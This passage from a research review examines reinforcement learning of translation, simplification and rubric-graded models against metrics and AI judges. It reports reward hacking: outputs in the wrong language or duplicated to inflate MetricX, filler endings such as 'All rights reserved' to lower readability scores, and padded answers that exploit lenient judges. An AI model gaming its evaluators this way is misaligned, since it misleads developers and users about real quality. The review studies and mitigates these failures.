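BLEURT would not have been a safe check on that system. Translations chosen by BLEURT also received inflated COMET scores, though the effect was weaker. The two metrics have similar designs and were trained on similar human ratings, and their scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75. Some of that correlation arises because both score good translations highly and the rest comes from shared mistakes, but the correlation alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

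Language models used as judges had the same problem. Choosing Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2 raised the average Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, rated the translations chosen by Prometheus slightly higher than ordinary output, and Prometheus also rated InstructScore's choices higher. Anyone using one judge to check the other would have concluded that the translations had improved.

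Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. They take translations that no metric helped to choose and train a statistical model to predict each one's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics. For a system that used COMET to choose its translations, they then replace the real COMET scores with the model's predictions. For example, if ordinary translations with certain chrF, xCOMET and MetricX scores usually get 87 from COMET, a COMET-chosen translation with the same scores gets about 87, even if COMET gives it 89.

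The adjustment only slightly improved how well COMET's rankings matched human rankings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, plain COMET scored 0.8277 and the adjusted version 0.8278. In comparisons with the strongest rival systems, the adjustment helped a little more, raising the score from 0.6775 to 0.6846. It can't remove all of the bias because the metrics used for the prediction are partly biased in the same direction. Switching to the least related metric, chrF, doesn't solve the problem either. Used alone, chrF scored only 0.5958, because it is too crude to rank good systems. A useful check has to be both accurate and independent, but the accurate translation metrics are mostly related to one another.

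### Reward hacking in multilingual translation

Choosing among 20 candidates can only pick an output the model was already likely to write. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each round of training starts from the outputs that the last round made more likely. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to improve translation among about a hundred languages. Many of these languages have few example translations, so the reward had to work without a reference translation. The researchers chose MetricX and reversed its sign, so that scores run from −25 to 0 and higher is better.

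MetricX does not account for which language a translation is in. For an English sentence about gymnastics safety that was meant to be translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. The best score in the set, −2.05, went to a Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety. The related metric xCOMET has the same flaw and gave the Korean translation 97.90 out of 100.

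Training made these errors common. LLaMAX3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 7.67% of its translations in the wrong language before training and 92.43% after training on MetricX alone. A much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also accept a reference translation as input, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first copy matched perfectly.

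Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by adding two checks. A program identifies the language of each output, and any output in the wrong language gets −25. A word alignment score then matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation, and it is high only if most words on both sides have a match. Suppose the source and the translation have 10 words each, with 9 matched pairs. The alignment score is 2 × 9 / (10 + 10), or 0.9. If the model pads the translation to 14 words without adding matches, the score falls to 2 × 9 / (10 + 14), or 0.75. They multiply the alignment score by 20 before adding it to the MetricX score, so the padding lowers the reward by three points, which is probably more than it would add to the MetricX score.

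The next table shows the effect of each step. SpBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. The xCOMET scores use a reference translation and count any output in the wrong language as a complete failure. Both metrics are averaged over translation from a set of representative languages.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
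| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The reward with only the language check is the most worrying case because it could pass for a success. The obvious failure disappeared and xCOMET rose by five points, but spBLEU was more than three points lower than before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to added content, but that may not fully explain it, because the outputs were slightly shorter than the original model's, though still longer than the references, which averaged 62 tokens. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have stopped there, and would even have preferred this model to the fully repaired one.

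With the full reward, the gains did transfer. Across 1,414 language directions, LLaMAX3 rose from 17.27 to 19.49 on spBLEU, from 64.97 to 71.34 on xCOMET and from 57.25 to 67.03 with Gemini 3 Flash as a judge. Some of the gain on xCOMET and Gemini comes from having fewer outputs in the wrong language, which count as failures on both. Liu and colleagues did not use spBLEU as a reward, but they did use it to choose the training languages and the weight of 20. Neither complication affects the human comparison. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, people preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%, and rated the two equal in 34%. From English into Kannada, they preferred the trained model's translation in 51% of cases and the original model's in 10%.

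Another comparison in the same study suggests that transfer weakens as training optimizes the metric further. Liu and colleagues also had the model write 32 translations of each sentence, picked the best according to the repaired reward, and trained the model to imitate those. This improved MetricX by 0.72 points and spBLEU by 1.55. Reinforcement learning improved MetricX by a further 1.30 points but spBLEU by only 0.67. It was still the better method on every metric, but each extra point of MetricX brought a smaller gain in overlap with human translations.

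### SARI and the difference between new texts and new evaluators

In simplification, the evidence against transfer is less one-sided, because in one study human ratings of simplicity improved along with the metric used as a reward. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an early neural model with a reward that combined SARI, an overlap metric, with scores for meaning and fluency. On news articles that professional editors had rewritten for children, SARI rose from 24.12 to 27.37. Human ratings of simplicity rose from 2.56 to 3.10 on a five-point scale, while ratings for preserving meaning barely changed, from 2.99 to 2.94.

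The starting point probably helped, because about 73% of the words in the editors' versions came straight from the source, and a model trained to imitate them learned to copy too much. SARI penalises copying, and people can also see that a copied sentence is no simpler, so reinforcement learning corrected a fault that almost any evaluator would have caught. SARI was much less reliable for comparing different kinds of system. An older system that mainly deleted words had the highest SARI score, 30.00, but people rated it 2.73 overall, against 3.23 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Google had the opposite experience with BLEU, which ranked two very different systems correctly but rose during reinforcement learning without any visible benefit.

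The Catalan study relied more heavily on SARI, with a length penalty to discourage padding. Before training, its model often kept writing past the end of the simplified sentence until it reached the length limit. These run-on outputs frequently scored higher on SARI than the same outputs cut off at the right place. The penalty allows an output to exceed the reference by up to five words, then reduces its reward steeply. A 30-word output with a 20-word reference keeps about 14% of its reward. Nearly half of the outputs triggered the penalty at the start of training, and at most 5% did by the end.

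They trained three copies of the model, one each on the English, Catalan and Spanish versions of the ASSET dataset, and tested all three in Catalan. One test used sentences from ASSET, which crowd workers had usually simplified by changing only a few words. The other used iDEM, a collection of expert simplifications.

| Model | SARI on ASSET | SARI on iDEM |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.75 | 43.31 |
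| Trained on Catalan | 50.42 | 42.82 |
| Trained on Spanish | 49.77 | 42.47 |
| Trained on English | 50.41 | 44.50 |

All three models improved on ASSET, but only the English-trained model improved on iDEM, by 1.19 (confidence interval 0.18 to 2.20). The other two had small losses that could be due to chance. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* offers one possible explanation, which is that machine translation of the dataset into Catalan and Spanish may have changed how simple its sentences were. The study had only one training run for each language, so it can't confirm this.

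Both tests used SARI and only the texts changed, so this result doesn't show a failure to transfer between evaluators. Even with a perfect evaluator, a gain can disappear on new texts because the model has learned patterns specific to its training data. Some source sentences may also appear in both the training data and the ASSET test data with different reference simplifications, which would inflate the models' ASSET scores. A gain that holds on new texts can still disappear under a new evaluator, but the Catalan study doesn't test for this because it has no second metric for simplicity and no human raters.

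With SARI, however, the two kinds of change are hard to separate fully, because the score depends partly on the references. Expert writers and crowd workers have different ideas about what a simple sentence looks like, and rewarding a model for matching one group's wording does not necessarily teach it to match the other's. Moving from ASSET to iDEM therefore also changed the standard of simplicity, even though the formula stayed the same.

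### Readability formulas as rewards

A readability formula needs no reference text, which makes it an attractive reward. In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to rewrite scientific abstracts for the public. They first tried the Automated Readability Index, which uses average words per sentence and characters per word. In early runs, the model learned to write very short summaries, sometimes of a single sentence.

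They later saved a version of this model from just before training became unstable. Its output had an average grade level of 12.6, down from 15.5 before reinforcement learning. On a second formula, Flesch–Kincaid, the grade level fell from 16.5 to 14.3, but this is weak confirmation because both formulas depend on sentence length, and the model had mainly shortened its sentences, from 20.6 words to 16.4. Its words were slightly shorter but not significantly more common, and much of the jargon therefore remained. The two formulas are related metrics, as COMET and BLEURT are, but here the shared weakness is visible in the equations.

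Wang and colleagues then rewarded short sentences and common words separately, with more weight on the words. One of the resulting models scored a grade level of 12.5 on the formula, almost the same as the earlier model, although the words it used were about 1.6 times as common.

The new reward also had a loophole. The models began to end abstracts with phrases such as "All rights reserved" and "(show more)". If an abstract has five sentences of 20 words, adding a three-word sentence cuts the average sentence length from 20 words to about 17, which lowers the readability index by more than a grade without making the abstract easier to understand. These endings became more frequent as training went on, and they appeared in other runs that used the readability index as the reward.

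The effect on meaning is harder to judge. Three of the researchers read ten rewritten abstracts from each model and found no invented facts, though texts from the model trained on the readability index often broke off before the end. They could not judge some cases. For example, one abstract said that zinc inhibits the "outward movement" of part of a protein, while the rewrite said that it stops the protein's parts "from moving". They could not tell without a specialist whether omitting the direction made the sentence false. They did not ask members of the public whether the rewrites were easier to follow.

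*Health Text Simplification* (Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues, 2024) covers cancer information for patients, where lost meaning matters more. One of its rewards combined the Flesch–Kincaid grade with similarity to the source. It lowered the grade level of Llama 3 8B's output from 8.96 to 7.38, but SARI also fell, from 25.15 to 20.44. With Llama 2 7B, the same reward lowered the grade level less and SARI rose slightly, so a readability reward doesn't always move the text away from human simplifications.

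They then replaced the similarity measure with a classifier that had learned to distinguish original sentences from versions simplified by nurses. Llama 3's SARI score jumped to 55.01. The same team of nurses had written the reference simplifications that SARI used, so the reward and the test had a common source, which makes the score weaker evidence than it looks. Despite the high SARI score, the output was no simpler by a readability formula. Its average grade level was 8.24, slightly above the 8.11 of the original sentences.

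Three nurse practitioners who had not written any of the simplifications compared some of the results with the human versions for 104 sentences. One set of results came from GPT-4, which Rahman and colleagues had not trained but had asked to revise each sentence up to three times, until the grade level was low enough and the wording still similar to the original. The reviewers preferred the human version for preserving meaning in 55% of judgments and GPT-4's in 10%. For ease of understanding, they preferred GPT-4's in 51% and the human version in 38%. Revising for a low grade level produced text that these reviewers found easier, but the text often lost some of the meaning.

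The reviewers also assessed a version of Llama 2 trained first on other medical simplifications and then with the classifier and the readability formula. In 84% of judgments, they considered its output and the human version equally good at preserving meaning. They found the human version easier to understand in 22% of judgments and the model's in 11%. The model's SARI score was 74.41 and GPT-4's was 22.86, which is consistent with the reviewers' judgments of meaning but not of ease. The reviewers did not assess the Llama 3 model whose SARI had fallen, so it is unclear whether its simplifications were worse or just worded differently from the nurses'.

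## The case that gains stay with the judge: rubrics graded by language models

Overlap metrics and readability formulas measure wording, so a model can often raise its scores without doing what the developer wants. A rubric can list specific requirements, such as unchanged dosages, and a language model can check for them however the text is worded. But the judge can be wrong about whether a text meets a criterion, and the rubric can leave out something important. Sceptics expect training to exploit both weaknesses.

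### From a rubric to a number

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a separate rubric for each question with the help of a reference answer. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, which is a common mistake. Here is what a rubric for rewriting a leaflet for patients could look like, with a judge's verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict |
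|---|---|---|
| Keeps every dosage in the original | 5 | Met |
| Explains each medical term in plain words | 3 | Not met |
| Adds medical advice that the original does not contain | −2 | Not met |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ignore the minus signs on the weights. They add up the weights of the good features that are present and the bad features that are absent, then divide by the sum of all the weights. This rewrite gets (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly marks the rewrite as explaining every term, the reward rises to 1. GRPO would then favour it over an equally flawed rewrite that the judge had marked correctly.

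The experiments below trained models to answer questions or write stories, not to rewrite text. Errors in judging a single criterion should also occur with rewrites, because a judge can overlook a missing dosage in a rewrite as easily as a missing fact in an answer. A rewriter may be less prone to adding material than a model that answers questions, because it has to stay close to a source text and its reward often includes a separate score for meaning.

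### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions. In each field, they trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results with the same rubrics but supplied no rewards. On answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

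A rising reward can reflect both real progress and undeserved credit. To separate them, the researchers compared each saved version of the model with the one from 25 training steps earlier and identified the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and all three panel models reject criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39%.

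With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers trained larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the medical questions with the weak judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

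These rates can make the damage look worse than it was. A noisy judge may withdraw credit at one check and restore it at the next, and such flips make up more of the new credit once real progress slows. The panel's scores show real progress. In medicine, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250 and ended at 0.353. The weak judge's gains therefore transferred partially to the panel and then shrank slightly, although Mahmoud and colleagues say that they did not transfer.

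They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by doctors, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost part of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost a quarter, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%. At its peak, the model's gain was about three quarters of the largest gain with the strong judge, so much of the weak judge's disadvantage came from training for too long. Each combination of judge and field had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

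The panel's grades are also imperfect. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The gap between these two models is much smaller than one would expect from their exploitation rates. This may be because GPT-OSS-120B shares some of the panel's mistakes, which the exploitation rate would not count.

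Mathematics avoids this difficulty because the correct answers are known. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, using small language models as judges. The judges saw the proposed solution but not the correct answer. As training went on, the judges accepted more solutions, while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that scores from a training judge and from a stronger judge of a different model family diverged. The paper interprets this as exploitation but notes that the stronger judge's errors might also have changed as the answers changed.

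### How judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected, and used language models to sort the cases by cause. One criterion in their data requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The table gives an invented example of each kind of error for that criterion.

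| Judge's error | Share of cases | What the answer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of the criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass (but nothing about dilution) |
| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | Blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy (but nothing about the cause) |
| Accepts a related but different point | 29.4% | Pregnant women need more iron to make red blood cells |

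GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. The trained model produced more answers of a kind that judges already tended to mark too generously, and apparently didn't need to discover an unusual trick. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical tasks called "vacuous credit", where a judge gives a high score for a criterion although the required information or action is missing.

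A rubric for rewriting could have the same problem. "Keeps every dosage" requires checking each dosage in the leaflet, but a judge may give full credit after finding only most of them.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't use a judge, called the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the trained model's instructions and have the model write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then compute the model's average log-probability per token on those answers, once with the rubric in the instructions and once without it. The gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it.

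Suppose the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. When the model doesn't see the rubric, it is now more likely to write the sort of answer it writes when it does.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Any two measures that rise early in training will be somewhat correlated, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's score had been falling for some time. The gap was therefore a useful signal of when to stop training.

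It can't show whether the rubric is any good, though, because it compares the model only with its own behaviour when following that rubric.

In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric. This is hardly a practical alternative to training for question answering, since the rubric contains much of the answer. But a rewriter's criteria are often the same for every text, so a developer can put them in the prompt. It would be worth measuring how much that achieves before training anything.

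### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When given the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

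| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and the model went from satisfying 27.6% of them to 42.5%. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%, and performance on them fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it wrote more. Answers that satisfied more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was hardly related to those criteria.

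However, the instructions for the comparison without rubrics favored shorter answers. The prompt told the judges to rate conciseness, count false claims, and mark a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also used the number of errors rather than their share of the claims, which works against long answers. So the reversal is partly due to the two sets of instructions giving different weight to a long answer's extra content. No human readers took part in the comparison.

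The overall rating without a rubric fell less after training with a stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. The reversal was also milder on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating of the medical model trained with the strong judge fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. This may be because the answers grew less, from 2,067 characters to 3,444. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, but this seems a less likely explanation because the judges in this comparison did not see those rubrics.

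Training with a rubric can lead to a small improvement, rather than a reversal, even when the judges have no rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares models trained with and without a rubric in the reward, on a task that involves retrieving documents and writing an answer. Two judges from different model families scored the answers without the rubric. Both favoured every model trained with a rubric, and the average quality score rose from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting and from 0.753 to 0.762 in another.

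### Overoptimisation

The weak judge's HealthBench scores rose and then fell, a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimisation it fell even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

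Gao and colleagues model the change in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. Choosing the best of n outputs produces a gain of d(α − βd), and reinforcement learning produces a gain of d(α − β log d). Here α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. In the first formula, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

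They also show why simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point on the proxy raises expected quality by V / (V + N), where V is the variance of quality and N is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, each point on the proxy brings half a point of quality, a transfer ratio of 0.5. Further optimisation never lowers expected quality. This fits the earlier coding experiments, in which moderate random noise in the reward did little harm. Quality falls only if there are errors of another kind, such as ones that become larger or more common as the model's outputs change.

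The achievable gain also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the gain grows roughly with the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. The formula fitted the paper's experiments very well, but those experiments also used a large reward model in place of human raters.

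### Scaling up generative reward models

Gao and colleagues studied reward models that output only a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that write out which of two stories is better. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for stories on Reddit, and it matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used its preferences to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict.

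The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train story-writing models. In each step, the model wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the less accurate, verdict-only judge scored higher under the gold evaluator. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons.

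More training could also make a judge a worse source of rewards. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Xie and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between accuracy and usefulness with their probes. Larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer. Among the verdict-only judges, the one with 14 billion parameters trained the best 4-billion-parameter writer, but among the reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

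One run clearly shows overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the rating from the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, however, the weakest restraint on how far the writer could move from its starting point led to the highest gold rating. The risk of overoptimisation depended on the judge as well as on the amount of optimisation.

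There are good reasons to doubt that the verdict-only judges trained better writers. The gold evaluator was also a verdict-only model from the Qwen3 family, so it may have shared their preferences, much as related translation metrics do. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results. When Raychev and colleagues had another Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side's story in 42, little better than chance. In one case that the gold evaluator rated highly, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Anyone reading several of them would notice this, though a person reading them one at a time might not.

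### Where this conflicts with the case for cheap judges

Much of this evidence is compatible with the finding by Plesner and colleagues that cheap judges can be good enough. They too found that very weak judges can do harm and that accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not reliably predict training results. A cheap judge is also not necessarily weak. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, was one of the 12 judges that Plesner and colleagues selected for training, alongside much more expensive models.

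There is some disagreement over how much the choice of judge matters. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. Still, the gains were not limited to the judge used in training. GPT-4o-mini, which was one of the training judges, also graded all the results. On a subset of questions with a tighter length limit, it gave 0.296 to the model trained with its own grades and 0.317 to the model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1.

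The length limit had a large effect in that test. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, 97% of answers hit the limit of about 4,000 characters, and the trained model scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. With a much higher limit, the model trained with the same judge scored within the range above. Training with a judge that agrees closely with frontier models on individual criteria can still produce a model that writes far too much.

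The studies' main disagreement is over what counts as an improvement. Plesner and colleagues' reference judges scored answers using each question's rubric. However good the judges are, this kind of test may show a gain if a model meets more criteria by writing longer answers with more mistakes. Their legal and financial answers grew much longer, but they did not compare the answers without a rubric. Xie and colleagues' human readers could see the rubric's headings. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric, but their judges were language models with instructions that favoured brevity. None of these studies asked people who had not seen the rubric which answers they preferred.

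## The case for rewarding what the rewritten text achieves

A developer can reward a rewrite for how much it improves the output of the system that will use it, rather than for the score a metric or judge gives the rewrite itself. For example, if a text is being edited so that it translates better, the reward can be the improvement in the translation. The developer then doesn't have to define a good edit in advance, and a rewrite that sounds good but doesn't improve the translation gets no reward.

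Such a reward still depends on which system uses the text and how that system's performance is measured. A rewriter could overfit to one translation system or to the metric that scores the translations. Tests of whether the gains transfer can change either the system or the metric, and the most informative tests change both.

### Editing text before translation

Lyu and colleagues call their version of this approach RLSR (reinforcement learning for source rewriting). The rewriter is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Its reward is the change in the translation's score on xCOMET-XL, the smaller version of xCOMET, when a fixed system translates the edited text instead of the original. The metric compares each translation with a human reference and with the original text, not the edited one, so an edit that drops a fact will usually lower the score. The reward therefore partly replaces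 a separate score for meaning.

Subtracting the score for the original's translation makes the reward easier to interpret but hardly affects training, because it lowers the score of every rewrite of a given text by the same amount. An untouched copy earns zero, a harmful edit earns less, and a helpful one earns more. The trained rewriters returned the source unchanged only 6% to 8% of the time. Lyu and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate the best of 16 candidate rewrites. That model copied the source in 76% to 90% of cases, and the translations were slightly worse than with no rewriting.

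They trained a separate rewriter for each of six translation systems and tested it on 16 language pairs. For comparison, they prompted untrained models to make the text easier to translate. The table gives error scores from GEMBA, which prompts Gemini 3 Flash to find translation errors and was not used in training. Lower scores are better.

| Translation system | No rewriting | Prompted 4B | Prompted 235B | Trained 4B |
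|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 27B | 8.73 | 8.99 | 7.23 | 7.36 |
| Gemma4 31B | 6.38 | 7.01 | 6.09 | 6.00 |
| Translategemma 27B | 5.97 | 6.15 | 6.01 | 5.69 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.62 | 15.54 | 13.98 | 13.92 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.81 | 21.99 | 20.10 | 19.94 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained for translation | 19.05 | 19.19 | 17.01 | 17.22 |

The trained rewriter did about as well as a prompted model almost 60 times its size. Prompting the small model was unreliable and lowered the xCOMET scores of all six systems' translations. Training raised the scores for all six by 0.28 to 1.14 points.

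Results on a third metric, MetricX, were a little less favourable. With three of the systems (Gemma3, Gemma4 and Qwen3 30B), the trained rewriter roughly matched or beat the 235-billion-parameter model on xCOMET but trailed it on MetricX. A small part of the gain may therefore be specific to xCOMET, which would be mild metric interference, though the GEMBA scores suggest that most of the gain is not.

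Lyu and colleagues swapped the rewriters trained for Gemma3 27B and Qwen3 30B to test whether each was specific to its own translation system. With its own rewriter, Qwen3's GEMBA score, where lower is better, improved from 15.62 to 13.92. With Gemma3's rewriter it improved to 14.07, which is 91% of the gain. Gemma3 did slightly better with Qwen3's rewriter than with its own, scoring 7.11 against 7.36. Nearly all of the gain therefore remained when both the translation system and the metric changed. A single rewriter trained on the combined improvement for both systems did at least as well as either separate one. This is good evidence of transfer, but it covers only two systems, both general-purpose language models of similar size.

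The edits help explain why the gains carried over. The two trained rewriters' output had a typical similarity to the source of 0.85 and 0.69, where 1 means identical text. The prompted 235-billion-parameter model scored between 0.09 and 0.19, depending on the prompt. It rewrote almost everything, including text that needed no help. Asked to paraphrase a sentence calling Donald Trump an "infantilised diaper king" with a button for ordering Diet Coke, it dropped the image and added "a whimsical touch" that is not in the source. The trained rewriter changed only the British spelling of "infantilised". Both trained rewriters made the same repair to the phrase "x amount 30 days or whatever", which would probably be hard for most translation systems to translate.

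### Rewriting search queries with expert advice

Search success is easy to measure, but it can be a poor training signal. A hit-or-miss reward, which is 1 when a search finds the answer and 0 when it doesn't, often gives every rewrite in a group the same score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. If each rewrite of a hard question has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all eight rewrites in a group fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

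*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, by Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard, uses a reward that combines search success with a judgment of the query. The rewriter is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The search engine and the model that answers from the retrieved passages stay fixed.

The retrieval part of the reward adds points for each passage that contains the answer. A passage ranked first scores 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5, with less for lower ranks. The program divides the total by 2.13, the sum of those three values, and caps the result at 1. It then reduces this score if the query omits words or names from the question, or is badly formed.

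For the other part, a judge scores the query as 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria. The weights are 0.35 for keeping the intent of the question, 0.25 for keeping important names and terms, 0.25 for being specific, and 0.15 for being a clean single-line query. Suppose only the passage in second place contains the answer, and the query gets full marks except for a 1 for being specific. The retrieval score is 0.63 / 2.13, or 0.30, and the rubric score is 0.875. With a weight of 30% on the rubric, the reward is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.875, or 0.47. A query that finds the same passage but loses an important name gets less than 0.40, whereas a hit-or-miss reward would give both queries 1.

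The rubric came from expert assessments of 100 question-rewrite pairs. For each pair, the expert marked whether the retrieved passages answered the question and scored the rewrite on the four criteria. Bansal and colleagues turned these assessments into instructions for the judge. Before training, they checked whether the judge's scores followed held-out expert labels and whether the judge ranked strong rewrites above weak ones.

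Checking the rubric first is sensible, but the anchors in the judge's prompt came from the same 100 pairs used for the check. The labels were therefore not entirely new to the judge, which weakens the check. The paper also gives no figure for how closely the judge agreed with the labels. The experiments used general-knowledge questions and a general-purpose version of the rubric, although the paper is mainly about specialist fields such as finance.

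The next table shows how often the rewards differed within a group of eight rewrites from the untrained model, and how often each trained model's searches found the answer among the first 3 or 10 passages. The last row covers three weights for the rubric.

| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in first 3 | Answer in first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.91% | 83.32% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 67.96% | 80.82% |
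| Retrieval score in a few broad steps | 17.5% | 68.54% | 80.95% |
| Graded retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.94% | 81.96% |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.62–74.00% | 83.91–83.94% |

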